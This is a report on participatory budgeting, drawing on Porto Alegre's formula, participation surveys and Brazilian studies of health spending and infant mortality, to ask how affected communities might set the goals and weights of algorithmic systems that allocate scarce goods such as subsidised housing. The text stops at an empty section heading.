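# Lessons from participatory budgeting for letting affected communities set AI allocation goals

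## What is participatory budgeting, and what would it mean to set an AI system's allocation goals?

Participatory budgeting is a recurring process in which residents propose, discuss and vote on how to spend part of a public budget. City governments run most of these processes, though schools and prisons have also tried them. *Participatory budgeting* (Kotanidis and Recchia, 2024), a briefing for the European Parliament, lists five features that distinguish the process from an ordinary public consultation: the discussion is about how to spend a limited sum, anyone in the population can join, the process repeats, participants deliberate in public, and the organisers report which proposals went ahead and why others did not.

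Public bodies and charities also share out things that residents rarely vote on, such as flats for homeless people, donated kidneys and surplus food. Software increasingly helps choose who gets them, and somebody has to specify what counts as a good choice, which is the system's allocation goal. Could the people whose chances depend on that goal set it together, much as residents of some cities set spending priorities? The answer depends partly on what those residents actually decided. Porto Alegre, the Brazilian city that made participatory budgeting famous, let them decide much more than most of its imitators have.

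### Porto Alegre's budget year

The first large-scale participatory budgeting exercise began in 1989 in Porto Alegre, a state capital in southern Brazil with about 1.3 million people. Some small Brazilian cities had experimented earlier, often giving residents only an advisory role, according to the *CEPA strategy guidance note on Participatory budgeting* (2022) from UN CEPA, a United Nations expert committee on public administration. *Porto Alegre* (Abers, Brandão and colleagues, 2018) describes a wealthy core surrounded by informal settlements. In 1991, under 2 percent of people in the central budget region lived in such settlements, compared with 73 percent in the northeast region. Neighbourhood leaders often rallied votes for politicians in exchange for personal favours and promises of basic services. The left-wing Workers' Party won the 1988 municipal election. It wanted to open up public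 decisions and shift spending toward the poor, but didn't have much of a plan for doing either.

Porto Alegre's first attempt at participatory budgeting went badly. Santos (1998), who attended meetings and interviewed participants, reports in *Participatory Budgeting in Porto Alegre* that personnel costs took about 96 percent of the 1989 budget and left 3.2 percent for investment. The city had planned 42 kilometres of paving for the communities and completed none of it. Twenty-five officials and sixteen residents attended one regional meeting the next year. Then spending controls, a reformed property tax and larger transfers from the federal and state governments raised investment to 17 percent of the budget by 1992, and the city built what participants had chosen. Attendance at the official meetings rose from under 1,000 in 1990 to 10,000 in 1993. Santos credits both the money and the city's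 strict compliance with the decisions, so a sponsor (the body that owns the money or the system) that copies only the meetings may not get the same results.

By the mid-1990s the process had settled into a yearly cycle, organised around sixteen regions of the city and, from 1994, five themes such as transport and health. In March residents met without the city government to collect their demands. At the first round of assemblies, in March and April, officials gave an account of the previous year's plan, and attendees elected some of the delegates who would follow the process that year. Neighbourhood associations and other groups held meetings until June to rank their demands. Each region chose its most important sectors, such as paving, housing or sewage, and ranked particular works within each sector, such as which street to pave first.

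In the second round, in June and July, participants elected two councillors from each region and each theme to a citywide participatory budgeting council. Councillors served for one year, could be re-elected once, and could be recalled by a two-thirds vote of their region's or theme's delegates. The council met weekly. It spent August and September on revenue, expenditure and the general criteria for dividing the money, and the mayor's office sent the budget proposal to the elected city chamber on 30 September. From then until December, the council worked through the investment plan item by item. The city printed the finished plan as a booklet, which delegates used to check on construction.

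The planning office screened demands for technical and economic viability, and it could add works of its own. Its staff and their colleagues also set the agenda of council meetings and held most of the information, which some councillors resented. But the city had reorganized parts of its administration to handle what the assemblies produced. In *Participatory Budgeting as if Emancipation Mattered*, Baiocchi and Ganuza describe how every municipal department had to appoint facilitators who helped residents draft workable projects, and how technical changes went back to participants. The city chamber could still legally amend or reject the budget, but its members saw a political risk in voting against a plan that thousands of residents had helped to write.

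The formula is the part most directly relevant to algorithms. For each kind of work, every region received a grade on three criteria: how much it lacked, how many people lived there, and how high the region itself had ranked that kind of work. The council set a weight for each criterion to determine how much it counted relative to the others. Multiplying each grade by its weight gave the region's points, and its share of all the points determined its share of the investment. Santos works through the 1997 paving budget for the poorly served Extremo Sul and the central district, Centro.

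| Criterion and weight | Extremo Sul | Centro |
|---|---|---|
| Streets lacking paving (weight 3) | 80.21% unpaved, grade 4: 12 points | 0.14% unpaved, grade 1: 3 points |
| Population (weight 2) | 20,647 people, grade 1: 2 points | 293,193 people, grade 4: 8 points |
| Region's own priority (weight 3) | highest, grade 4: 12 points | very low, grade 0: 0 points |
| Total | 26 points | 11 points |

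The city divided 20 kilometres of paving among the regions in proportion to their points, which totalled 262. Extremo Sul got 9.9 percent, or 1,985 metres, and Centro got 4.2 percent, or 840 metres. Extremo Sul, the underserved region, got more because of how the criteria were weighted. With population at 3 and the other two criteria at 1, the same grades would have put Centro ahead by 13 points to 11. It is a bit odd that Centro got anything, given how little it had left to pave, but its points for population made up for its lack of need, as can happen with any score that adds criteria together.

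Participants kept arguing about the formula and changing it. The first method, in 1991, concentrated 70 percent of investment in five priority regions, and the city abandoned it after the other eleven objected. Two early criteria were also dropped. One rewarded "popular mobilization in the region", and critics saw that a region could stage participation to earn points. The other graded a region's importance to the city as a whole, which was vague enough to leave the judgment to the technical staff who assigned the grades. The same overhaul added population and the region's own priority as criteria. The weights changed again for the 1998 budget, to 4 for need, 4 for the region's priority and 2 for population.

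### The version that spread

In most participatory budgeting programmes today, people submit ideas, officials and participants turn the feasible ones into costed projects, residents vote, and the sponsor carries out the winning projects while participants monitor the work (Kotanidis and Recchia). In the simplest form, residents only choose among projects that someone else has defined.

Barcelona is a recent example of the project vote. Barcelona City Council's *Nearly 30,000 people take part in the prioritisation stage* describes a budget of 30 million euros for neighbourhood investments between 2025 and 2027, with technical work on the shortlisted projects before the final ballot. Barcelona City Council's *Participatory Budgets to transform 76 citizen initiatives into real projects* (2025) reports that 48,796 residents took part in the last stage that May, casting 211,812 votes and choosing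 76 projects. The city had a rule for fair shares, which divided the money among districts using income, population and area, but residents voted only on the projects and not on that rule.

Baiocchi and Ganuza think this is the general pattern. They divide the Porto Alegre model into a communicative side, the open meetings and their rules, and an empowerment side, the institutions that tied those meetings to the government's decisions. These included a council in which participants could revise the rules of the process and the principles of social justice behind the formula. They argue that as the model spread, other governments adopted the meetings but mostly did not give participants the same power. In Europe, they find that the budgets are small and discretionary, and that participants may set the rules of their meetings but not decide which part of the budget is open to them.

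Wampler and Touchton (2017), in *Participatory budgeting*, report something similar from Indonesia, Kenya, Mozambique, the Philippines, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda. Newer programmes were far less likely than the first wave in the 1990s to have rules that sent more money to underserved communities. In Uganda, officials had begun inviting the participants, who no longer introduced proposals or voted on the government's. The evidence comes from a workshop and country reports by NGO professionals, so it indicates the direction of change but provides no rates. Still, it fits what Baiocchi and Ganuza saw elsewhere.

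The fullest primary count of participatory budgeting processes in governments and other institutions is a few years old. *The Participatory Budgeting World Atlas* (Dias, Enríquez and Júlio, 2019) used data from a network of local authors to count between 11,690 and 11,825 processes in 71 countries. Europe had about 4,600, South America 3,100, Asia 2,800 and Africa 960. North America had 178. To qualify, a process had to let participants decide on all or part of an institution's budget, include both a decision phase and an execution phase, and recur.

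The number is uncertain. Dias and colleagues suspect that figures for up to three countries are inflated or out of date, and they know that they missed other countries. Some processes exist because national law requires them. Peru requires participatory budgeting and had 1,869 local government processes, while Poland made it compulsory for 66 cities in 2018, as Kotanidis and Recchia note. They add that Brazil itself has largely abandoned it since 2020. Oficina's *World Atlas of Participatory Budgeting* (2021) used a definition that excludes purely consultative exercises and requires full implementation of what participants decide. On its website, Oficina's *Orçamentos participativos no mundo* gives two figures for the period after the pandemic, 10,081 and 4,032. These are so far apart that "thousands" is about as precise as a current total can safely be.

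### The layers of an allocation system

In this report, an allocation system is software that ranks or selects people, places or organisations to receive something scarce. Computer scientists also use "resource allocation" for dividing processor time or network capacity among computing tasks, which is a separate subject. Esnaashari, Bright and colleagues (2023) made the same distinction in *Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources*, a review of 75 papers on systems for health care, disaster relief, organ transplantation, homelessness and welfare.

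In *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, Das (2022) poses four questions for the designer of any such system: what counts as a desirable outcome, how different people would fare under different allocations, how the system can get the best results within the limits of fairness, and what incentives it creates, including incentives to cheat. The design can be divided more finely into five layers. Suppose a city has 100 subsidised flats and 1,000 homeless households.

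The first decision is who is eligible. The city might consider only people in shelters, or it might also include families sleeping on a relative's floor. A household that isn't eligible never gets a score, so no later decision can help it.

Setting an allocation goal also means deciding which outcome counts. Das takes three principles from the political theorist Jon Elster, who studied how institutions ration scarce resources. An institution can give priority to those who are worst off beforehand, those who will be best off afterwards, or those who gain most from the resource. Most US homelessness services lean toward the worst off. Some selective public schools admit the pupils who will end up strongest, even if the school adds little. Battlefield medics treat the people for whom treatment makes the largest difference, passing over those who will recover anyway and those they cannot save.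 Das does not think any of the three is right everywhere. Transplant systems commonly favour sicker patients, even where choosing healthier ones earlier might produce better results overall, because people find it harmful to live in a society that might abandon them.

Where more than one outcome counts, the system needs weights to trade them off. Hard limits are conditions that no score can override, such as the number of flats available. A city might also reserve places for people fleeing domestic violence. In Porto Alegre, a rule barring paving money for regions with less than 1 percent of their streets unpaved would have ruled out Centro's 840 metres of paving, whatever the weights.

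The last layer is the model that predicts outcomes, which is usually built with machine learning. For the flats, it would estimate how likely each household is to stay housed with a flat and without one. Das points out that this is hard because nobody observes the same household both ways, human behaviour is difficult to predict, and the records may hold few cases of certain kinds of household receiving certain services. Prediction is mostly a question of fact, whereas the other layers are mostly questions of value. But someone who appears only to be building a model can easily settle those value questions by default. For example, someone who chooses to predict emergency hospital visits because the hospital has good data has also chosen which outcome counts.

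Researchers do not always argue for their choice of goal. Only about a third of the papers that Esnaashari and colleagues reviewed considered ethical issues when choosing one. Some systems prioritised the most vulnerable, others sought the best outcome or the largest benefit, and others minimised waiting time or cost. Health care accounts for 71 percent of the papers, so the review is weaker evidence about housing or welfare.

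A small example shows what is at stake in the weights. Two applicants want one flat, and the system scores each from 0 to 1 on need and on expected benefit. Applicant A has a need of 0.9 and an expected benefit of 0.3. Applicant B has 0.5 and 0.8. Put a weight of 0.7 on need and 0.3 on benefit:

- A scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72
- B scores 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.59

A gets the flat. If the weights are reversed, with 0.3 on need and 0.7 on benefit, A's score drops to 0.48, B's rises to 0.71, and B gets the flat, even though nothing about either person has changed.

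The ranking flips where the weight on need is five-ninths, or about 0.56. A leads whether need counts for 0.6 or 0.9, so choosing between those weights would not affect these two households, though with 1,000 households it would probably change the order of some other pair. At equal weights B leads by only 0.65 to 0.60, so the prediction starts to matter as much as the values. If the model had underrated A's benefit by a little more than 0.1, correcting the mistake would put A in front. The other layers can decide the case regardless of the weights. A limit that houses everyone with a need above 0.85 first gives A the flat, and an eligibility rule requiring an expected benefit of at least 0.4 removes A from the list. A community that sets only the weights while someone else controls the other layers could therefore have little influence over who gets the flat.

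### Which budgeting step would match which layer

The Porto Alegre council is the closest precedent for setting an allocation goal. Its members debated criteria and weights, which a formula then applied to regions the councillors knew by name. A vote on projects is a weaker guide. Choosing a playground over a bicycle lane is more like choosing which of two applicants should get a flat, a decision that a housing agency would presumably be very reluctant to put to a public vote. If participatory budgeting matches the setting of AI allocation goals at all, the parts would correspond roughly as follows.

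| Budgeting step | Layer of the allocation system | What would happen there |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on which demands can compete | Eligibility | Affected people decide who may enter the list |
| Assemblies and proposals | Outcome that counts | They propose results worth aiming for, such as staying housed or leaving danger |
| Screening by officials | Hard limits | Officials state what law, safety and supply require, and participants add limits of their own |
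| Debate and vote on criteria | Weights | Participants decide how much each outcome counts |
| Construction | Prediction model | Engineers build the model and apply the agreed goal |
| Monitoring | All five | Participants compare who received the good with what they had decided, then revise the goal in the next cycle |

This correspondence is a hypothesis, and there are reasons to doubt it. Porto Alegre mostly provided shared goods to whole areas, whereas a flat or a kidney goes to one household or patient and leaves others without. Residents can also see whether the city has paved a street, but a household that misses out on a flat cannot see whether need had a weight of 0.5 or 0.6, or whether that weight decided its case.

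## Who takes part in participatory budgeting?

Most residents of cities with participatory budgeting never take part. In Porto Alegre, attendance at the main assemblies had reached 16,612 by 2001, according to the Inter-American Development Bank's *Assessment of Participatory Budgeting in Brazil*, but that was only a little over 1 percent of the population. Broader counts give higher percentages. WRI, a research institute, reports about 40,000 people at budget meetings in 1999, or roughly 3 percent. Participedia's *Porto Alegre Participatory Budgeting Cycle 2005-2007* (2009) cites a survey from the late 1990s in which 8.4 percent of adults said they had attended at least once in the previous five years.

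The Harvard University team that wrote the Bank's assessment thinks low percentages like these are misleading. Families and neighbourhood associations often sent one or two people and took turns, so the team estimates that for every participant there were at least five others who could not come that day. This is plausible, but the estimate seems to rest largely on what officials, delegates and community groups told the team, and all of them had reasons to overstate participation.

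Turnout elsewhere is in a similar range. Barcelona's 2025 vote drew about 3 percent of the city. In New York, more than 50,000 people, or about 0.6 percent of the city, took part in the round that OIDP's *A Research and Evaluation Report on Participatory Budgeting in New York City* covers, up from 17,000 a year earlier, though only some council districts offered the process. McDonough (2026), in *Participatory Budgeting in Europe*, reports that 22,000 people have voted in South Dublin since 2017. That is around 7 percent of the county's roughly 300,000 residents, but the vote moves to a different one of its seven electoral areas each year, so most residents have had very few chances to vote.

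People choose whether to take part in participatory budgeting, so a low turnout could mean that a small and unusual group is deciding for everyone else. A turnout of 1 percent would matter much less if organisers chose the participants by lottery.

### Poorer than whom?

Porto Alegre's participants were poorer than the city as a whole. *Participatory Economic Democracy in Action* (Marquetti, Schonerwald da Silva and Campbell, 2012) reports surveys by CIDADE, a local NGO. In 2002, 69.3 percent of people at the assemblies had household incomes of up to four times the minimum wage, compared with 43.5 percent of households in the city. If total turnout was about 1.3 percent, only roughly 2 percent of the poorer group attended, though this was about three times the rate for everyone else (0.7 percent).

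Other groups that usually have less political influence were also well represented. About half of participants in 2000 had not finished Brazil's eight-year primary school, and 57 percent in 2005 were women. In *Participation, Activism, and Politics*, Baiocchi found no sign in his 1998 survey that Black residents were under-represented, although he had to estimate participants' race. Business owners, the upper middle class and trade unions mostly stayed away. The Harvard team heard several explanations for why richer residents did not take part, including that they had few urgent needs for services and that they saw the process as a way to keep the poor quiet.

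The World Bank has noted that very poor people lack representation in participatory budgeting, which seems to contradict these surveys. Both could be right, because the lowest income band in the surveys runs up to two minimum wages and so puts a cleaner with a steady job in the same group as someone with no income.

Most of the New York evidence instead compares participants with election voters. The Urban Justice Center (2012) used people who had voted in the 2009 city council election. In District 8, 22 percent of participatory budgeting voters had household incomes below $10,000, compared with 4 percent of election voters. Latinos made up 48 percent of participatory budgeting voters and 39 percent of election voters. The difference is large, but the comparison leaves out everyone who took part in neither vote. If 30 percent of the district's residents had household incomes below $10,000,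 participatory budgeting would be far more inclusive than the election but would still under-represent the poor.

The same thing can happen with migrants. In the larger New York round, 28 percent of voters were foreign-born. That looks low against the whole population, more than a third of which is foreign-born, but it may look better against the electorate, which excludes non-citizens. In that round, nearly 60 percent of voters identified as people of colour and 30 percent had household incomes of $25,000 or less. DNAinfo (2013) reported that in an earlier round only a third of voters were people of colour and almost a quarter had incomes below $35,000. Council districts joined and left between rounds, so the citywide profile could change a lot even if the same kinds of people voted within each district.

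Public Agenda, a US research organisation, applied the harder test in a number of North American communities by comparing participatory budgeting voters with census data. PublicCEO reports that lower-income residents were over-represented or on par in most of them, Black residents were over-represented or on par in nearly all, and 62 percent of surveyed voters were women. So the favourable New York result probably isn't only due to comparing participants with an unrepresentative electorate. Representative participation doesn't settle every question about equality, though. Su (2017) argues in *Beyond Inclusion* that New York's process has both disrupted and maintained racial hierarchies.

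There is much less evidence for poorer countries, where researchers more often describe the rules than count participants. Indonesian law has required citizen participation in municipal and village budgeting since the 2000s, and some programmes there hold women-only forums, according to Wampler and Touchton. They don't say how many more women take part as a result. In Uganda, officials invite the participants, so a survey of attendance would mostly show whom officials prefer to invite.

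An allocation system would need another comparison group, the affected community. If a city asked people to help set the weights for allocating its 100 subsidised flats, that community would be the homeless households whose chances of getting a flat depend on the system, including those it does not select. A meeting that matched the city's census could still include hardly anyone who has ever slept in a shelter.

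### Who gets past the first meeting

Most of the figures so far describe people who attended an assembly or voted. In Porto Alegre, the delegates and councillors were better off than the people who elected them. Marquetti and colleagues report household incomes for 2002.

| Household income | Assemblies | Delegates | Council | All households in the city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 minimum wages | 39.4% | 23.7% | 21.7% | 22.7% |
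| 2 to 4 minimum wages | 29.9% | 31.8% | 28.3% | 20.8% |
| Above 4 minimum wages | 30.7% | 44.5% | 50.0% | 56.5% |

The poorest households dominated among participants, but not among elected delegates and councillors. Their share of those positions was about the same as their share of the city, which is still unusual for an elected body. The drop was steeper for people with little schooling. Those who had not completed primary school made up 50.8 percent of participants in 2000, 37.1 percent of delegates and 23.1 percent of the council.

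Baiocchi's 1998 survey shows a similar drop for education but none for income. People with low incomes were 33 percent of participants and 34 percent of councillors. The two surveys define low income differently, and the council had fewer than 50 members, so one person could move its percentages by about two points and small differences there mean little. The rise in women's share of council seats, from about 10 percent in the early years to around 45 percent in the second decade, is large enough to take seriously.

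Baiocchi finds that each extra year of experience in the process raised a person's chances of election by 25 percent, and each extra tie to a civic organisation raised the odds by 55 percent. Being retired raised the odds by more than 200 percent. Sex, education and poverty had no significant effect on election once he accounted for such factors. Women reported speaking less often than men at meetings, but this difference disappeared among people with enough years of participation.

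He takes this as evidence that there was little discrimination in the meetings themselves, and his observations of district meetings support him. But someone with a job, a long bus ride and children to feed has less time to build up years of experience. If a statistical model holds experience constant, her disadvantage will appear as inexperience, even though it still keeps her off the council. The Harvard team found that transport and lost time were significant burdens for poorer participants. In the state of Rio Grande do Sul, which ran its own participatory budget from 1999 to 2002, women's participation fell sharply when meetings were further from home.

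New York's first round fits this pattern less well, at least for race. In District 8, Latinos were 46 percent of people at the neighbourhood assemblies and 48 percent of voters. Across the assemblies, 87 percent of Black participants made specific budget proposals, compared with 81 percent of Asian and 79 percent of Latino participants, and Black participants were the most likely to volunteer as budget delegates. Participation at the proposal stage can also skew by age. The median age was 52 in the City of Sacramento's *Participatory Budgeting Pilot Idea Collection Participant Demographics*, which covers 508 people.

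### What inclusion measures have achieved

Sponsors have tried many ways to bring in people who usually stay away, but they have rarely measured the effects well. Most of the available numbers are counts of people who came. A convincing test would compare similar districts with and without a given method, or at least the same district before and after adopting it.

Letting more people vote is the easiest measure to define. South Dublin lets anyone who lives in the area vote, whatever their age or citizenship. The Fulcrum reports that New York lets residents as young as 11 take part. In the large New York round, nearly a quarter of voters reported a barrier to voting in regular elections. This is probably the best single number in favour of wide eligibility, although it doesn't distinguish legal bars from other difficulties.

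Some sponsors give young people a separate budget. *Participatory Budgeting and the Reduction of Social Exclusion* (Bednarska-Olejniczak and Olejniczak, 2024) describes one in Massamá and Monte Abraão, Portugal, for people aged 11 to 22. Thirty of them drew up the rules of participation, 458 helped gather 102 proposals, and 1,251 voted. Writing the rules is closer to setting an allocation goal than voting on a project is, but far fewer young people took part in it.

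Paid outreach has many supporters, but few have measured its effect. Rio Grande do Sul had 36 staff for its participatory budget in the first two years and 75 in the next two. Attendance was 188,528 in 1999, 281,926 in 2000 and 378,340 in 2001, then fell to 333,040 in 2002, an election year. The Harvard team links the higher attendance to the larger staff. However, attendance rose by about 93,000 before the extra staff arrived and by about 96,000 in the year after. The staff may well have helped, but attendance may also have grown because the programme was new and people were still hearing about it.

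In South Dublin, community development workers promoted the vote among local groups, and a professional facilitator ran workshops where residents could develop their ideas. Council staff and local politicians told McDonough that this reached people who would not otherwise have joined. They are not neutral, and McDonough had trouble recruiting participants from marginalised groups to interview. The staff also acknowledged limits. They thought members of marginalised groups took part more when they lived in better-off areas, because those areas had stronger community networks. Some winning projects took several years instead of the promised one, which risked damaging the trust the outreach workers had built.

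In-person polling and translation are sensible measures, but their effects have hardly been measured, and nobody seems to have worked out how many additional voters they bring in. Bednarska-Olejniczak and Olejniczak describe a Colombian municipality that set up local voting points and sent staff to the homes of older and disabled people. McDonough recommends paper ballots and guidance in several languages so that older people and migrants are not shut out of online votes.

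The evidence for reserved seats is somewhat better. São Paulo set quotas for marginalised groups among its participatory budgeting delegates. *Can participatory democracy become "inclusive"?* (García-Espín, 2024), a review of research from several countries, cites a study by Hernández-Medina which found that the number of delegates from these groups increased and that the process approved measures relevant to them. A quota almost guarantees the increase in delegates, so the approved measures are better evidence that the new delegates had some influence.

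Sponsors are not always allowed to use such tools. Polish law requires cities to choose projects by a vote and lets them divide the budget only by territory. Before the law, some Polish cities had separate budgets for young people or for particular problems. Bednarska-Olejniczak and Olejniczak argue that the current rules are based on the assumption that everyone in an area has much the same needs, which lets the active majority decide what those needs are. Warsaw allocates 30 million euros a year this way.

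### When poorer people come in large numbers

García-Espín concludes from her review that gains in inclusion are usually small and often temporary. Poorer and working-class people have joined participatory bodies in significant numbers only under exceptional circumstances, when parties or social movements mobilised them and the wider political culture encouraged them to see politics as their business. Her examples include Bologna in the late 1970s, where unions and neighbourhood groups joined the new district assemblies, and Venezuela's community councils in the 2000s. She thinks design tools such as facilitators and training help, but depend on these conditions.

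The North American surveys don't really count against García-Espín, because she is mostly asking when large numbers of people take part. Poorer residents in those surveys often matched their share of the census without anything like a mass movement, but a group can be fairly represented in a very small turnout. If 1 percent of a city's residents vote, and a third of both voters and residents are poor, the process is representative by income even though 99 percent of poor residents did not vote.

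Porto Alegre is her leading exception. The governing Workers' Party was popular with poorer residents, and the city quickly carried out many of the early proposals. In the first year, districts with more civic associations had higher attendance. Baiocchi finds that in every later year, a district's poverty predicted its attendance, but the strength of its associations did not. Participedia's account stresses practical incentives. A neighbourhood that brought more people to the assembly got more delegates, the formula favoured areas with poor services, and people could see new drains and paving in nearby neighbourhoods that had taken part. City organisers also worked in poor areas with little history of civic organisation.

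These incentives were mostly absent from the citywide thematic assemblies, where the middle classes and professionals dominated. Belo Horizonte had the same experience with its meetings on general city policy. The Harvard team thought the benefits of such discussions seemed remote to poorer people, for whom attending was expensive. This is a discouraging precedent for allocation goals, because a debate over whether need should have a weight of 0.5 or 0.6 is much more like a thematic assembly than like a meeting about which street to pave.

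Belo Horizonte's separate budget for housing is a more hopeful precedent. To register, families had to own no property, earn less than five minimum wages and have lived in the city for at least two years, and they joined associations organised by a movement of people without homes. In the 2001–2002 cycle, 32,260 families belonged to registered associations and 13,257 of them, or 41 percent, attended the assemblies. Participation in participatory budgeting is normally 1 to 3 percent. The rate was higher here partly because it excludes eligible families who never joined an association. But these families also badly needed housing and were already organised.

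They also had a reason to attend that an allocation system probably shouldn't copy. Delegates divided the new homes among regions and associations partly according to participation, so a family that stayed away could reduce its association's chances. Porto Alegre had already removed a similar reward for turnout from its formula. Tying homes to attendance creates a further problem, because the households least able to attend a meeting may be the ones that most need a flat.

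## Does participatory budgeting move money toward poorer and marginalised groups?

Participatory budgeting probably moved a modest amount of money toward poorer and marginalised groups in Brazil. Cities that adopted it spent a larger share of their budgets on sanitation and health than comparable cities did, and there is decent though disputed evidence that fewer infants died there. There is less evidence from other countries, and some of it suggests the opposite.

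Porto Alegre's record is impressive but doesn't settle whether participatory budgeting moves money toward poorer and marginalised groups. *The Effects of Participatory Budgeting on Municipal Expenditures and Infant Mortality* (Gonçalves, 2013) quotes World Bank figures showing that, between 1989 and 1996, the share of households with water service rose from 80 to 98 percent and the share of residents on the municipal sewage system from 46 to 85 percent. The city's investment budget was also growing fast in those years, so it might have made some of these improvements anyway. Researchers had to compare many cities to find out what the programme added.

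### Sewers, clinics and infant deaths in Brazil

Gonçalves followed 3,650 areas covering the whole of Brazil from 1990 to 2004. Most were single municipalities, and 228 of them used participatory budgeting for at least one four-year mayoral term. For each outcome, she estimated an equation of this form:

outcome = area effect + year effect + b × participatory budgeting + controls

The area effect removes permanent differences between places, such as geography, and the year effect removes changes that affected the whole country at once. The controls are the mayor's party, the area's total budget and a separate trend for each state. The main estimate, b, measures how much more the outcome changed in areas using participatory budgeting than elsewhere.

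In the full sample, participatory budgeting was associated with spending 3.3 percentage points more of the budget on health and sanitation. This is a large shift, because that category made up only about 11 percent of the average budget in 1990. Total spending per person did not change, so other categories lost money: housing and urban works fell by 1.5 points, education and culture by 1.2, and administration and planning by 1.0. Infant mortality was lower by about 2 deaths per 1,000 infants.

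The adopting areas were richer, better educated and more urban than the rest, so Gonçalves repeated the analysis with stricter comparisons. In one, she matched each adopter to a non-adopter with similar income or schooling. In another, she dropped the non-adopters and used only the differences in when adopters started and stopped.

| Comparison | Extra budget share for health and sanitation | Fewer infant deaths per 1,000 |
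|---|---|---|
| All 3,650 areas | 3.3 points | about 2 |
| Adopters and matched non-adopters | about 2 points | about 1 |
| Adopters only | 1.2 points | about 1 |

The estimated reductions in infant mortality are 5 to 10 percent of the rate at the start of the period. They shrink as the comparison gets stricter, as one would expect if the adopting cities had already been improving faster than others. The two lower estimates are significant only at the 10 percent level. But even 1 fewer death per 1,000 infants would mean 10 fewer deaths a year in a city with 10,000 infants.

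Some of the extra spending recorded as health and sanitation may have paid for road paving. Paving usually accompanies new drains and sewers, and Gonçalves notes that municipal accounts usually record it under health and sanitation. Porto Alegre's participants ranked paving among their top three priorities in 12 of the 13 years from 1992 to 2004.

The extra money also explains little of the fall in infant deaths. Gonçalves estimates that moving 3.3 percent of the budget into health and sanitation would ordinarily prevent fewer than 0.2 infant deaths per 1,000, under a tenth of the drop in her full sample. Most of the fall would have to come from cities using their existing spending more effectively, or from some other difference between adopters and the rest. She does find that shifting 10 percentage points of the budget into health and sanitation was associated with about 1.6 fewer deaths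 per 1,000 under participatory budgeting, compared with about 0.4 fewer without it. She attributes this to residents monitoring the works more closely. Adopters might also have spent the money on different things, such as sewers in unserved neighbourhoods, or they might have been better run.

Touchton and Wampler (2014), in *Improving Social Well-Being Through New Democratic Institutions*, found larger effects, especially in cities that kept the programme for a long time. They studied the 253 Brazilian cities with at least 100,000 residents from 1989 to 2008, counting each city in each year as one observation. They matched about 1,100 observations with participatory budgeting to others without it that were similar in population, wealth, politics and region. Participatory budgeting was associated with 11 percent lower infant mortality and 6 percent higher spending per person on health and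 sanitation. Cities that had used it for eight years or more had 19 percent lower infant mortality than cities in their first four years, and spent an estimated 23 percent more on health and sanitation than cities without it.

An earlier study, *Voice, Votes, and Resources* (Boulding and Wampler, 2010), found much less. Among Brazil's 220 largest cities, those with participatory budgeting spent a slightly higher share on health and education, but there was little evidence of better outcomes. Wampler worked on both studies, and the later one extended the earlier one's data, so the difference probably isn't due to the researchers' sympathies.

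The period studied probably explains much of the difference. Boulding and Wampler's data ran from 1991 to 2000, when most programmes were young. Gonçalves counted 12 municipalities with participatory budgeting in the 1989–1992 mayoral term, 51 in the next and 119 in the one after. Many of the programmes in the earlier study were therefore in their first four years, and Touchton and Wampler found no significant difference in health and sanitation spending between cities at that stage and cities that never adopted participatory budgeting. The two studies are quite compatible, at least on spending.

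The two studies also measured different outcomes. According to a review of evaluations, *The impact of participatory budgeting on health and wellbeing* (Campbell, Escobar and colleagues, 2018), Boulding and Wampler looked at poverty, inequality, life expectancy and literacy as well as infant mortality. They found small reductions in the worst poverty. A new sewer can reduce infant deaths within a year or two but won't improve adult literacy. Touchton and Wampler concentrated on infant mortality because it can change quickly and because health was a priority for participants. That choice is reasonable, but their favourable result covers only one outcome, which they chose partly because it was likely to change.

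Gonçalves's study period overlaps heavily with Boulding and Wampler's, so timing can't fully explain their different results. She had five more years of data and yearly death records for thousands of places, including smaller municipalities. A change of 1 death per 1,000 is much easier to detect in a sample of that size than among 220 cities.

### Cities that chose to adopt

Mayors decided whether to introduce participatory budgeting, and they could later drop it. The cities that had it were therefore not a random sample, so differences between them and other cities could have causes other than participatory budgeting.

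The Workers' Party is the most obvious alternative explanation. It wanted to spend more on the poor with or without participatory budgeting, and its mayors governed about half of the municipalities that used it from the mid-1990s. To separate the two effects, Touchton and Wampler estimated infant mortality for four kinds of city. They estimated 29 deaths per 1,000 births in cities with neither a Workers' Party mayor nor participatory budgeting, 27 with only the mayor, 26 with only participatory budgeting, and 23 with both. Participatory budgeting therefore does not seem to be just a proxy for the party, although it was associated with better results under mayors who believed in it.

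The spending estimates for the same four groups are harder to believe. Cities with both the party and the programme spent 812 reais per person on health and sanitation, compared with 275 for the programme alone, 234 for the party alone and 192 for neither. Participatory budgeting is very unlikely to have tripled this spending. Touchton and Wampler suggest that mayors from the party had better access to federal money after it won the presidency, which would inflate the programme's apparent effect in those cities.

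A city's finances could also have influenced whether it adopted participatory budgeting. Only 78 of the 186 municipalities with Workers' Party mayors in 2001–2004 used it. Gonçalves says the others typically either had nothing left for new investment after paying debts and wages, or were governed in coalition with other parties. If so, having the programme was partly a sign that a city could afford to build things. Her control for the total budget does not fully account for this, because two cities with equal budgets can have very different debts.

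Meanwhile, across Brazil, health and sanitation rose from 13 to 23 percent of municipal spending between 1990 and 2004, and infant mortality fell from 48 to 33 per 1,000 between 1991 and 2000. Gonçalves's year effects remove changes that reached every city equally, but not the effects of national programmes that reached some cities before others. Touchton and Wampler accounted for one such programme, the cash transfer Bolsa Família, and still found that participatory budgeting was associated with lower infant mortality. *Public engagement for public health* (2020) reports a similar result after considering participatory budgeting alongside national social programmes. But the main models in the two larger studies do not control for the Family Health Program, which sent primary care teams into poor areas from the mid-1990s and could easily have reduced infant deaths on its own.

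Touchton and Wampler found that cities in their first four years of participatory budgeting already had lower infant mortality than cities that never adopted it, yet did not spend significantly more on health and sanitation. If the programme saves lives by moving money, spending should change first. Those cities may have quickly learned to spend better, but they may also have been healthier to begin with, so readers should be cautious about crediting the programme. The result for cities with eight or more years of participatory budgeting has a related problem, because mayors presumably kept the programme where it was working and where the city government was stable. A city that abandoned it after four years might not have done nearly as well by continuing.

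Participatory budgeting still seems likely to have shifted one or two percentage points of the budget toward sanitation and health. The shift appears in all of Gonçalves's comparisons, and census data offer some support. Between 1991 and 2000, the gap between adopting areas and the rest widened on sewer connections, though it narrowed on most social indicators. A fall in infant mortality is plausible, but it was probably closer to 1 death per 1,000 than to 2. Poorer families probably gained the most, because they were the most likely to lack sewers and lose infants, but this is an inference, since none of the studies followed individual households.

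### New York and other cities

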